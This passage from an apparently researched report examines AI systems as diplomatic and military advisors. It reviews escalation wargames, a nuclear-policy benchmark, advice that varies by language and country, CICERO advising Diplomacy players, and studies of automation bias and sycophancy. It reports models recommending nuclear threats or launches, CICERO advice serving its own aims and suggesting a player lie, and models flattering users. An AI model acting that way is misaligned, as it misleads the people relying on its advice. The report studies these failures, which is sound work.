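Payne's data suggest that both the model and the game affect behaviour. GPT-5.2 acted very differently when the scenario changed. But in the same scenario about the loyalty of allies, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities in a 16-turn game. To learn how a model would handle a particular crisis, a ministry would need to test that model with the instructions it would actually receive.

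#### Earlier studies and the missing human comparison

Payne's work followed two studies from 2024. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, tested five models and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes to nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent actions were rare. The paper also describes similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk among them. These experiments, like multiple-choice tests of policy preferences, show what models choose to do, not how well they predict what someone else will do.

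The other 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to respond sensibly to differences in the opponent's character, an early sign of the problem GPT-5.2 had with Claude.

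Payne's simulation had no human players, so it can't show whether a minister or an experienced diplomat would have predicted GPT-5.2's last moves any better. Human leaders have made similar mistakes, and a few of the models' forecasts were quite perceptive. With only 21 games, luck could also explain some of the differences between the models. Newer versions have since surpassed all of them. The findings are most useful as a list of errors to look for in current systems.

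### Forecasting an opponent who wants to mislead

In most forecasting tournament questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, nobody who controls the outcome cares what the forecasters expect. A government planning a surprise attack cares very much, and will try to produce evidence that leads its rival to expect peace.

An average score can hide the resulting failure. Suppose a country shows restraint for 19 days of a crisis and attacks on the 20th. An advisor that puts the chance of attack at 5% every day is perfectly calibrated over the whole period, since the country attacks on one day in 20. But the advisor gives no more warning on the last day than on the first.

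A long record of restraint can make a forecast worse. Suppose one kind of opponent will never attack, and another will behave identically for 18 days and attack on the nineteenth. If an advisor initially thinks there is a 20% chance of facing the second kind, that estimate should still be 20% after 18 quiet days, because both kinds would have behaved the same way. An advisor that only extrapolates from the record would estimate a much lower chance of attack on the nineteenth day. A standard rule for events that have not yet happened adds one imagined attack and one imagined quiet day to the record, which gives (0 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 5%.

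The more an advisor relies on such records, the more an attacker gains by waiting. Metaculus reminds its bots in their standard prompt to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but an opponent who knows about it can exploit it.

Better access to information does not necessarily solve this, because an opponent can manipulate the information, as China did in 1950 when it moved troops into Korea at night to hide them from American aircraft. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, raises the same concern about AI systems that might warn of nuclear attack. Developers would have to train them on simulated data because there have been almost no real attacks, and an adversary might feed them false signals. Warning systems can also fail without interference. In 1983, a Soviet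 system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Whether an officer would doubt a more impressive system depends on how people treat its advice.

AI forecasts are likely to be most useful where the opponent has little reason or ability to distort the evidence. An AI advisor could estimate how much a war would cost, how long it would last or how neutral countries would respond. It could also help judge an opponent's intentions by looking for a test that a deceiver would find hard to pass. In the example above, suppose the government asks its rival to move its missiles back from the border. A restrained rival would agree 80% of the time, and one that was planning an attack only 20% of the time. The chance that the rival is planning an attack then falls from 20% to about 6% if it agrees and rises to 50% if it refuses,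 so either answer is stronger evidence than all 18 quiet days.

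## How advice varies with the model, the wording and the country advised

A government in a dispute may ask an AI advisor what to do, as well as what its rival will do. The recommendation can depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which a prompt lists the options. Suppose again that states A and B would both accept any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 rather than go to war. An advisor equally likely to tell A to demand 0.45, 0.55 or 0.65 recommends 0.55 on average, which B would accept. But one time in three the demand is too high, and the talks fail if A insists on it. This random variation is noise. An advisor that always recommended 0.45 to one country and 0.65 to another in the same position would be biased.

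### Eight models on nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such advice varies. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation in a crisis, and 25 each on arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons (proliferation), and how to stop another state from building them (non-proliferation). The researchers changed the country in the main role and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times between July and October 2026, giving 380,560 answers.

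In one escalation scenario, an adversary's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model advises that country and chooses which of five options to recommend: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear weapons. No answer counts as correct, so the benchmark can only compare the models with each other.

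| Model | Nuclear threat or use, escalation | Same answer in all five runs, escalation | Against cooperating, arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 49% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 47% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 37% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 25% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 31% | 72% |

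Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether two models really differed by repeatedly shuffling their answers within each scenario and checking how often chance alone produced as large a gap. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, ten on arms control, five on non-proliferation and none on proliferation. The models agreed on proliferation because almost every answer advised against building nuclear weapons. They still varied on arms control, where the share of answers against cooperating ranged from 41% to 72%, but the tests were less able to detect real differences there because it had a third as many scenarios as escalation.

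A model's caution in a crisis is a poor predictor of its advice on a treaty. Claude recommended nuclear options less often than most models, but it advised against arms control more often than five of the other seven. The developer's country is also a poor predictor, since ERNIE, DeepSeek and GLM all come from China but differed in their advice. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries. It found that American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction between the United States and China.

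### Whether to join an agreement

The arms-control scenarios come closest to negotiation, because in them the model advises a state on whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread. In one, activists press a nuclear power to join a treaty banning nuclear tests, while weapons officials warn that the ban would hold back its arsenal. The model can recommend joining or staying out.

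On average, the eight models advised against cooperating in 54% of their answers. The test's design may partly explain this. Every arms-control prompt included an extra phrase reporting an official concern. In the test-ban scenario, the concern was that the treaty might give rivals an advantage. Jensen and colleagues did not run a version without these phrases, so nobody knows how much they changed the answers.

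The models also had no way to ask for better terms. When the researchers repeated three arms-control scenarios with "None of the above" added as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Many of the original refusals may therefore have been rejections of the specific terms, which is normal in a negotiation. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 54% figure greatly overstates the models' opposition to agreements.

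### Asking the same question again

All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts where other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. Gemini was the most consistent, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

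The researchers caused some of this variation deliberately. They set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 1, and shuffled the options before every run. The order of the options had a large effect on recommendations about arms control, where Llama chose whichever option came second 65% of the time. Because the order was random, this means listing cooperation second instead of first raised the chance that Llama would recommend it by about 30 percentage points. By the same calculation, the increase was 27 points for Qwen, 24 for GPT-5.2 and 19 for ERNIE, but almost zero for Gemini.

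Jensen and colleagues do not regard the order of the options as a major concern. That is reasonable for their averages, because shuffling the options cancels out the effect. But when an official asks only once, the order can still affect the answer.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces noise. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its runs on some question, an official who follows the majority of five independent runs will get that recommendation only about 6% of the time. A three-to-two split is also a sign that the model doesn't strongly favor either option. However, repetition makes a consistent bias worse. A model that recommends the threat in 80% of single runs will do so in about 94% of majority votes.

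Free-text advice also varies when the prompt stays the same. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored how much each pair differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In trial texts, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning produced 0.37. The researchers set 0.25 as the threshold for a real difference, and all five models exceeded it.

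One answer from GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. Another recommended spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences, and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also led to different advice, even at a temperature of zero. The score doesn't measure whether two sets of recommendations would lead to different outcomes. The models are also from 2023 and 2024. But the study rules out the multiple-choice format as the only cause of inconsistency.

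### Framing and language

For the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues also added sentences to the escalation scenarios. One said that the situation threatened the state's survival, and another that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Adding both raised the share of nuclear recommendations from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 17% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 25% for GLM. The other five models' shares did not change significantly. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's advice changed significantly.

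Some change in the advice may be sensible, because a threat to a state's survival is a reason to consider stronger measures. Colleagues' support for a nuclear strike is a much weaker reason, since it gives no new information about the opponent. The researchers always added the sentences about survival and colleagues' views together, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

The language of a prompt can matter far more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise the only nuclear-armed side in a fictional contest. A nuclear launch would win immediately, with no possibility of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages. These are some of the launch rates:

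| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, evenly matched | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, already winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

All three Claude models were more restrained in Japanese than in English, as was Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was already winning. The other five models usually launched regardless of the language. Switching away from English doesn't reliably produce restraint, since Gemini launched every time in French and Portuguese.

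Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately for Claude Sonnet, in the situation where it was already winning. With an English prompt, Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is more concerned with the victims, and Claude's reasoning in Japanese did refer to moral consequences that were not in the prompt. But the instruction to reason in English itself had a large effect, since Claude launched in only 40% of runs without it.

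The launch rates are weak evidence about real advice, because the prompt told the model to win a game in which launching guaranteed victory. The differences between languages are more informative. A ministry that tests a model in English and then uses it in French can't assume that the results still apply. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) found a similar problem in political writing, using 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. Language affected bias more than the developer's country did on Chinese issues such as sovereignty and human rights, while the developer's country better predicted bias on American governance and foreign policy.

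### The country that asks

The country's name changed the nuclear advice more than the added sentences did. These are averages across the eight models in the nuclear benchmark:

| Country advised | Nuclear threat or use, escalation | Against cooperating, arms control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 60% |
| India | 11% | 74% |
| Israel | 11% | 81% |
| China | 12% | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 59% |
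| France | 17% | 65% |
| Russia | 17% | 65% |
| Pakistan | 20% | 75% |
| North Korea | 31% | 82% |

GLM recommended nuclear options in 55% of its answers advising North Korea and 13% of those advising the United States. France ranks level with Russia, and China ranks below the United Kingdom, so the ranking does not simply divide Western countries from the rest. The models seldom recommended nuclear threats to Israel but usually advised it against arms control, so models that advise a country to show restraint in a crisis do not necessarily advise it to support treaties.

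An earlier benchmark by many of the same researchers had different results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, used 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention in other countries, cooperation, and alliances. In one, a state declares a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or occupy the disputed area. In another, a state must decide whether to join a trade agreement that would lower prices but could eliminate jobs. By changing the countries, the researchers turned the scenarios into 66,473 questions for seven models.

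In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and the small Llama 3.1 8B about 45% when the only choice was whether to use it. Three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. The results were much the same when the analysis included only the scenarios that all five countries shared. All the models recommended cooperation to each country more than 75% of the time, though somewhat less often to Russia, China and India.

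The United States received some of the most forceful advice in the first benchmark and the fewest nuclear recommendations in the second. These results are compatible because a model may readily recommend conventional force to a country while avoiding nuclear threats. They also come from different generations of models. The researchers ran the commercial models in the first study in December 2024, and newer versions have long since replaced them. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), the later published version, added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models. The other seven were the same, so its figures for particular models are now mainly of historical interest.

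The cause of these differences is uncertain. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes them to the text that models learn from. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, studied seven pairs of open models and concluded that geopolitical bias arises in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If that is right, an update could change a model's advice to particular countries, and a ministry would need to repeat its tests after each one.

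### Can different advice be correct?

States differ in their weapons, allies and military doctrines, so good advice to one may be bad advice to another. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack by a stronger opponent. Jensen and colleagues accept this point and do not call the differences in advice between countries bias, because their benchmark has no neutral standard to compare them with. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, so the models were using at least some relevant facts.

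Votes in the United Nations Security Council offer a standard of a kind. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, collected 66 draft resolutions that failed between 2013 and 2024. They told models to vote as each of the five permanent members, any of which can block a resolution by voting against it, and compared the results with the real votes:

| Country | Real votes against | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small | Qwen 2.5 72B |
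|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 63 | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| China | 12 | 46 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

All four models made the three Western members far more agreeable than they were. GPT-4o mini also had Russia oppose almost everything, although Russia voted against fewer than half of the drafts. The models were right to treat countries differently, but they got the differences wrong. Two reasoning models from early 2025 generally matched the real votes better, so current models may do better than those. Giving a model similar past votes and the speeches that explained them did not reliably improve its accuracy. On a 100-point scale, it raised GPT-4o mini's score for Russia from 41 to 59 but lowered Llama's from 72 to 54.

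*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026), a follow-up study, defines an unbiased baseline for each of five tests, though not all are convincing. In one test, the researchers falsely told models that a permanent member of the UN Security Council had vetoed a resolution and asked which one. They counted every accusation as bias, since nobody had vetoed it. All four models named Russia often and the United Kingdom almost never. But Russia votes against drafts most often, so it is a reasonable guess for a model that has to name a country.

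Even a perfect match with the voting record would only show that a model can predict what a government does. Rivals could use such predictions, but the government itself needs to know whether another course would serve it better. If models advise North Korea to make nuclear threats mainly because they associate the country with such threats, their advice is really a prediction of its behaviour. The benchmark can't establish whether this happens. A ministry could test for it by replacing its country's name with a neutral label and stating the relevant facts, such as its doctrine and alliances. If restoring the name changes the advice, the model is relying on something missing from the prompt, and it should be able to explain what that is.

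A second objection is that officials don't give their advisors multiple-choice tests. Jensen and colleagues reply that fixed options let them change one detail at a time and compare hundreds of thousands of answers, and that military planners also present leaders with a list of options. To check the format, they added "None of the above" to one prompt from each of 17 scenarios, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. The two experts who wrote the scenarios then judged which original option the model's alternative most resembled in each case. At least one expert picked the model's usual answer in 28 of the 40 cases, but both did in only 20.

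This partly supports the format, which seems to capture the general direction of a model's advice but leaves out the conditions and combinations of measures that negotiators work with. The escalation list also offers four kinds of threat or force but only one peaceful option, which in the example above means doing nothing that might escalate the conflict. A diplomat would probably want to propose talks, which League and Dawson's AI players could do because they wrote their own moves. No human experts answered the nuclear scenarios, so it is unknown whether experienced officials would recommend fewer threats or agree with each other more often.

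## What AI advice does to the judgement of the person who receives it

In an earlier example, A put its own chance of winning a war at 0.7, and no deal was possible until an advisor brought that estimate down to 0.5. Suppose the advisor correctly reports 0.5, but A's leader averages this with the original estimate and settles on 0.6. The talks fail although the advice was right. Averaging also does harm when the leader starts at 0.5 and a mistaken advisor reports 0.7. An advisor therefore helps only if the person it advises can tell good advice from bad, or at least knows how much weight to give it.

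### CICERO as an advisor

The closest experiment to an AI diplomatic advisor used the game Diplomacy. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) showed human players the moves and messages planned by CICERO, an AI that plays the game, as advice. Forty-one people, some of them veterans and others new to the game, took part across 12 games, and CICERO played the remaining powers. Each turn lasted ten minutes. The software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, and updated its suggestions whenever the player sent a message.

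| Player | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates are a poor measure of influence. At the start of a turn, 80% of the moves that novices had in mind already matched the advice, so accepting it often changed little. Players could also reject a message and then write nearly the same thing. When CICERO suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", meaning that both sides should block each other there, one player wrote, "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?"

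Gu and colleagues estimated the effect of advice on results with a regression of the supply centres that players gained or lost each turn, controlling for the power they played, their experience and the stage of the game. Players did best on turns with both kinds of advice. Move advice alone helped slightly, but message advice alone was associated with worse results. The coefficient for turns without any advice was about −0.05, which adds up to roughly one centre over a whole game. With advice, novices did about as well as veterans. In four of the five games with novices, the novices finished with more centres than they started with.

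Forty-one players is a very small sample for comparing four kinds of turn, and turns in the same game are not independent. A player who learns something from the advice on one turn still knows it on the next, which would make the advice look less useful than it was. But CICERO filled 43 of the 84 seats, so the advisor was often predicting what copies of itself would do. A foreign ministry would not have that advantage against most governments. Gu and colleagues don't explain why message advice alone was associated with losses. Reading the suggestions may have used up negotiating time, but with so few players the result could also be due to chance.

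When a player wanted to ally with another power, the advisor sometimes recommended moves hostile to that power. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served CICERO's aims rather than the player's. This fits CICERO's design, since it planned only one turn at a time. In one game, Italy captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. The advisor suggested that Italy feign ignorance and tell Russia, "I thought you were lying". The player ignored this, asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and held the city.

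Veterans said the move advice often matched their own plans and sometimes gave them interesting ideas, but could be short-sighted and overlook cooperation between allies. They may therefore have shown good judgement by accepting little of it. A novice, who is more likely to need the advice, is also less likely to notice when following it would ruin an alliance.

### People bargaining with a language model

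A larger experiment tested whether people bargain better with a language model's help. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours, so some trades would benefit both sides. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined.

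Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor proposed an action, a coach commented on the player's draft, and an agent, which Zhu and colleagues call a delegate, acted without asking for approval. Players could decline the help on any turn.

| Help available | Players who used it for an offer | Offers that led to a trade | Change in the group's share of possible surplus | Players who preferred it |
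|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 72% | 44% | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | 62% | 51% | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Agent | 65% | 48% | +8.4 points | 19% |

Zhu and colleagues compared their results with those of 72 groups from an earlier study, who had played without AI and achieved 53.7% of the possible surplus. Neither the advisor nor the coach made a detectable difference. The agent's gain looked significant by itself (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The gain is also suspiciously large, because it implies that groups with access to the agent achieved about 62% of the surplus, while the same AI achieved only 59.5% when it played all three seats. The researchers randomised the order of the three kinds of help but did not randomly assign anyone to play without AI, so differences between the two studies could account for part of the gain.

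Zhu and colleagues blame the advisor's poor results on a "human filter", meaning that people ignored or changed good suggestions. There is some support for this, since in games with the advisor, accepted offers made with its help created 3.2 units of surplus on average, compared with 2.7 for offers people wrote themselves. But the filter can't explain much of the difference between the advisor and the agent, because players completed 158 trades with the advisor's help and 160 through the agent, and the two sets were almost equally valuable. When total value is calculated as the number of trades times their average value, 88% of the gap between the two kinds of game comes from offers people made without help.

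Zhu and colleagues think that the agent's offers improved the trading for everyone, including players who weren't using it. If so, judging an advisor's effect on a negotiation requires looking at everyone's results, not just those of the person it advises. The time limit also put the advisor at a disadvantage, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took more than ten of them to answer. A negotiator with a day to consider a proposal would have more time to recognise a good suggestion, but also more time to find reasons to reject it.

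People can also use a model to prepare for a negotiation. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 267 people to prepare for a difficult conversation, such as asking a boss for time off when the relationship is already bad. A quarter used ChatGPT, a quarter read a negotiation handbook, and half used Trucey, a coach built on GPT-4.1 that gave advice and then played the boss in a rehearsal.

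The handbook did better than both AI tools on usability and how empowered people felt. Trucey reduced fear slightly more than ChatGPT did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In interviews, people said they liked rehearsing but found the AI's guidance wordy and fragmented, whereas they could review the handbook as a whole. Nobody in the study went on to negotiate, so the results show how ready people felt, not whether they would get a better deal. Fear can make negotiators give up too early, but reducing it helps only if their position is stronger than they had thought.

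### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

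#### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this subject in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and gave an answer. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch. The instructions described the source as either extensively tested or still in training, but the recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong in both cases.

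Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, and their results fit that prediction. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who had done badly during practice also switched more often.

However, switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, so it was reasonable to listen to an advisor described as well tested. The pattern is also weak, since the statistical models explain at most about 2% of the variation in who switched. Horowitz and Kahn collected these data in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so "a moderate background in AI" would describe a different group today.

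Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analysed only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, while the description made little difference to the public.

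The cadets had some training in AI, which may explain their better judgement, but the study can't establish this because they also volunteered for the survey, chose a military career, and answered three years later than the public did. Skill at the task probably mattered too. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and a statistical adjustment may not remove the whole effect of such a large difference.

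Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce algorithm aversion. The 45% figure is probably much too high. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they count 1,592 rounds for the public, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions gives 1,560). The AI should have agreed with the participant in about half of those rounds. If the count includes the rounds with agreement, it treats participants as rejecting good advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

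Classifying aircraft is simpler than making diplomatic decisions. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, the picture often shows which, and the advice is a single word. A diplomat who asks whether to accept a ceasefire gets a mixture of facts, predictions and value judgements, and may never learn whether the advice was right. The experiments show that people differ in how readily they follow a machine and that the description of the machine can matter, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how often a foreign minister would follow bad advice.

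#### A false alarm in a nuclear crisis

*AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis by Tao, examines something closer to a political decision. In its experiment, 113 people went through five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators, had 105 seconds to decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike, and then learned whether North Korea had attacked. Some also received an AI assessment based only on those indicators. In the fifth crisis, the indicators pointed to a low risk, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

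Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of people without an AI. These percentages match 11 of 35 people and three of 34, so the difference is large but depends on very few people. No group had a human advisor. People might have deferred as readily to a general who had been right four times, in which case the problem would be deference to any advisor with a good record.

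Participants had some reason to trust that record, but they mistakenly treated the AI's assessment as additional evidence when it came from indicators they could read for themselves. The same could easily happen in an embassy if an official reads the cables, asks a model to summarise them, and counts the summary as a second source.

#### Professionals who hesitate

In Christopher Whyte's best-known simulation, almost 700 security professionals dealt with an attack. Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where Whyte works, reports that they were more hesitant and doubted their own abilities more when AI ran the whole attack than when human hackers did, with or without AI's help. The underlying paper appears to be *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025), which describes decision makers from across the United States. It adds that the hesitation disappeared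 among people who thought AI could fully replace them at work. Professional education, which otherwise encouraged prudent choices, also had much less effect on this group.

People in that simulation faced an AI threat rather than receiving AI advice, so it is only indirect evidence about advisors. A second study by Whyte, *Bolts from the blue*, is more relevant. According to the VCU Wilder School, it compared military and policy professionals who had no AI, AI as a decision aid, or AI with the authority to act. They hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI had the authority to act, but behaved much as they would in any crisis when it was only an aid.

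Hesitation can help in some crises and be dangerous in others. Waiting for more intelligence could have prevented a launch in Tao's last scenario. But where each side fears that the other will strike first, a government that stops to check may believe it is losing its only chance to strike first, and a rival may misread its silence. The second result is also only partly reassuring, because people who treat an AI aid like any other staff work will probably fit its advice to what they already believe.

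### How certainty spreads from the advisor

Advice can change how sure people are as well as what they decide. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict other people's incomes and to rate their confidence in each answer. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that showed its own confidence, and then another 40 alone. Their confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and stayed there when they worked alone again. Working with the AI had not necessarily made them better at the task, so their calibration changed too.

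Whether an AI's expressed confidence improves a person's calibration depends on how confident the person was to begin with. Someone who is right 65% of the time but feels 85% sure would be better calibrated after working with an AI that expresses 65% confidence. An AI that always expresses 90% confidence would make the same person's calibration worse. In a negotiation, misplaced certainty can matter as much as a wrong estimate. In the earlier example in which B can make a safe offer or a low one, the low offer is better for B whenever the chance that A is strong is below two thirds. If B's leader lowers their estimate of that chance from 70% to 60% only because the advisor sounded sure that A was bluffing, they will switch to the low offer, which risks war.

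Li and colleagues' result also weakens the case for a common plan for combining people and machines, which is to let whichever is more confident decide. If a person's confidence drifts towards the machine's, comparing the two no longer shows which is more likely to be right.

#### Agreement among several advisors

One precaution is to ask more than one model. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better*. They had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether somebody on a speed date wanted to meet again, then revise them after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one, but five brought no further improvement.

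When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. Agreement deserves more weight when the advisors' errors are unrelated. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time, because all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in only 2.7%. If they always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, and the person reading the three answers can't tell from their agreement which case applies.

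Tsuchiya and Baba varied the number of AIs but did not control how much they agreed, which differed from question to question. Questions on which the AIs agreed may have differed in other ways, so the evidence on panel size is stronger than the evidence on agreement. Their AIs were simple statistical models that predicted separately, whereas officials who paste one chatbot's answer into another and ask for its opinion do not get a separate judgement. Tao also ran the nuclear scenario on two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the last crisis. After advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times.

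#### Advice that agrees with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, raises users' certainty because they mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival is bluffing and asks an advisor whose independent judgement is right 80% of the time. If the advisor judges independently and agrees, the leader can reasonably become 90% sure. If the advisor agrees with whatever the leader says, its answer contains no information and the leader should stay at 70%. If the advisor echoes the leader half the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement justifies a rise to only 78%.

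A leader who doesn't know which kind of advisor is answering will probably become too certain when it agrees. In this example, disagreement is equally informative from an advisor that echoes the leader half the time and one that never does, and it should lower the leader's confidence to 37% in both cases. An official who suspects sycophancy should therefore give little weight to a model's approval but take its objections seriously.

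The order of events matters because a model can only echo a view it has been given. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the coach received the player's draft before commenting, while the advisor made its proposal first. Accepted offers made with the coach's help created 2.9 units of surplus, compared with 3.2 for those made with the advisor's. The coach may have deferred too much to the draft, or the players may have ignored good criticism. Zhu and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

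### A leader with a personal AI

A minister can read the ministry's assessment and then ask an AI assistant on a phone about it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor who can predict what the personal AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the decision maker will ask it.

Let m be the leader's initial estimate, x the official report and y the personal AI's answer. The leader ends up with

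(m + a·x + b·y) / (1 + a + b)

where a and b are the weights given to the two advisors relative to the leader's own view, and b is zero if the leader doesn't consult the personal AI. The official advisor picks x to keep this result as close as possible to a target, which may be the truth or something the institution wants the leader to believe.

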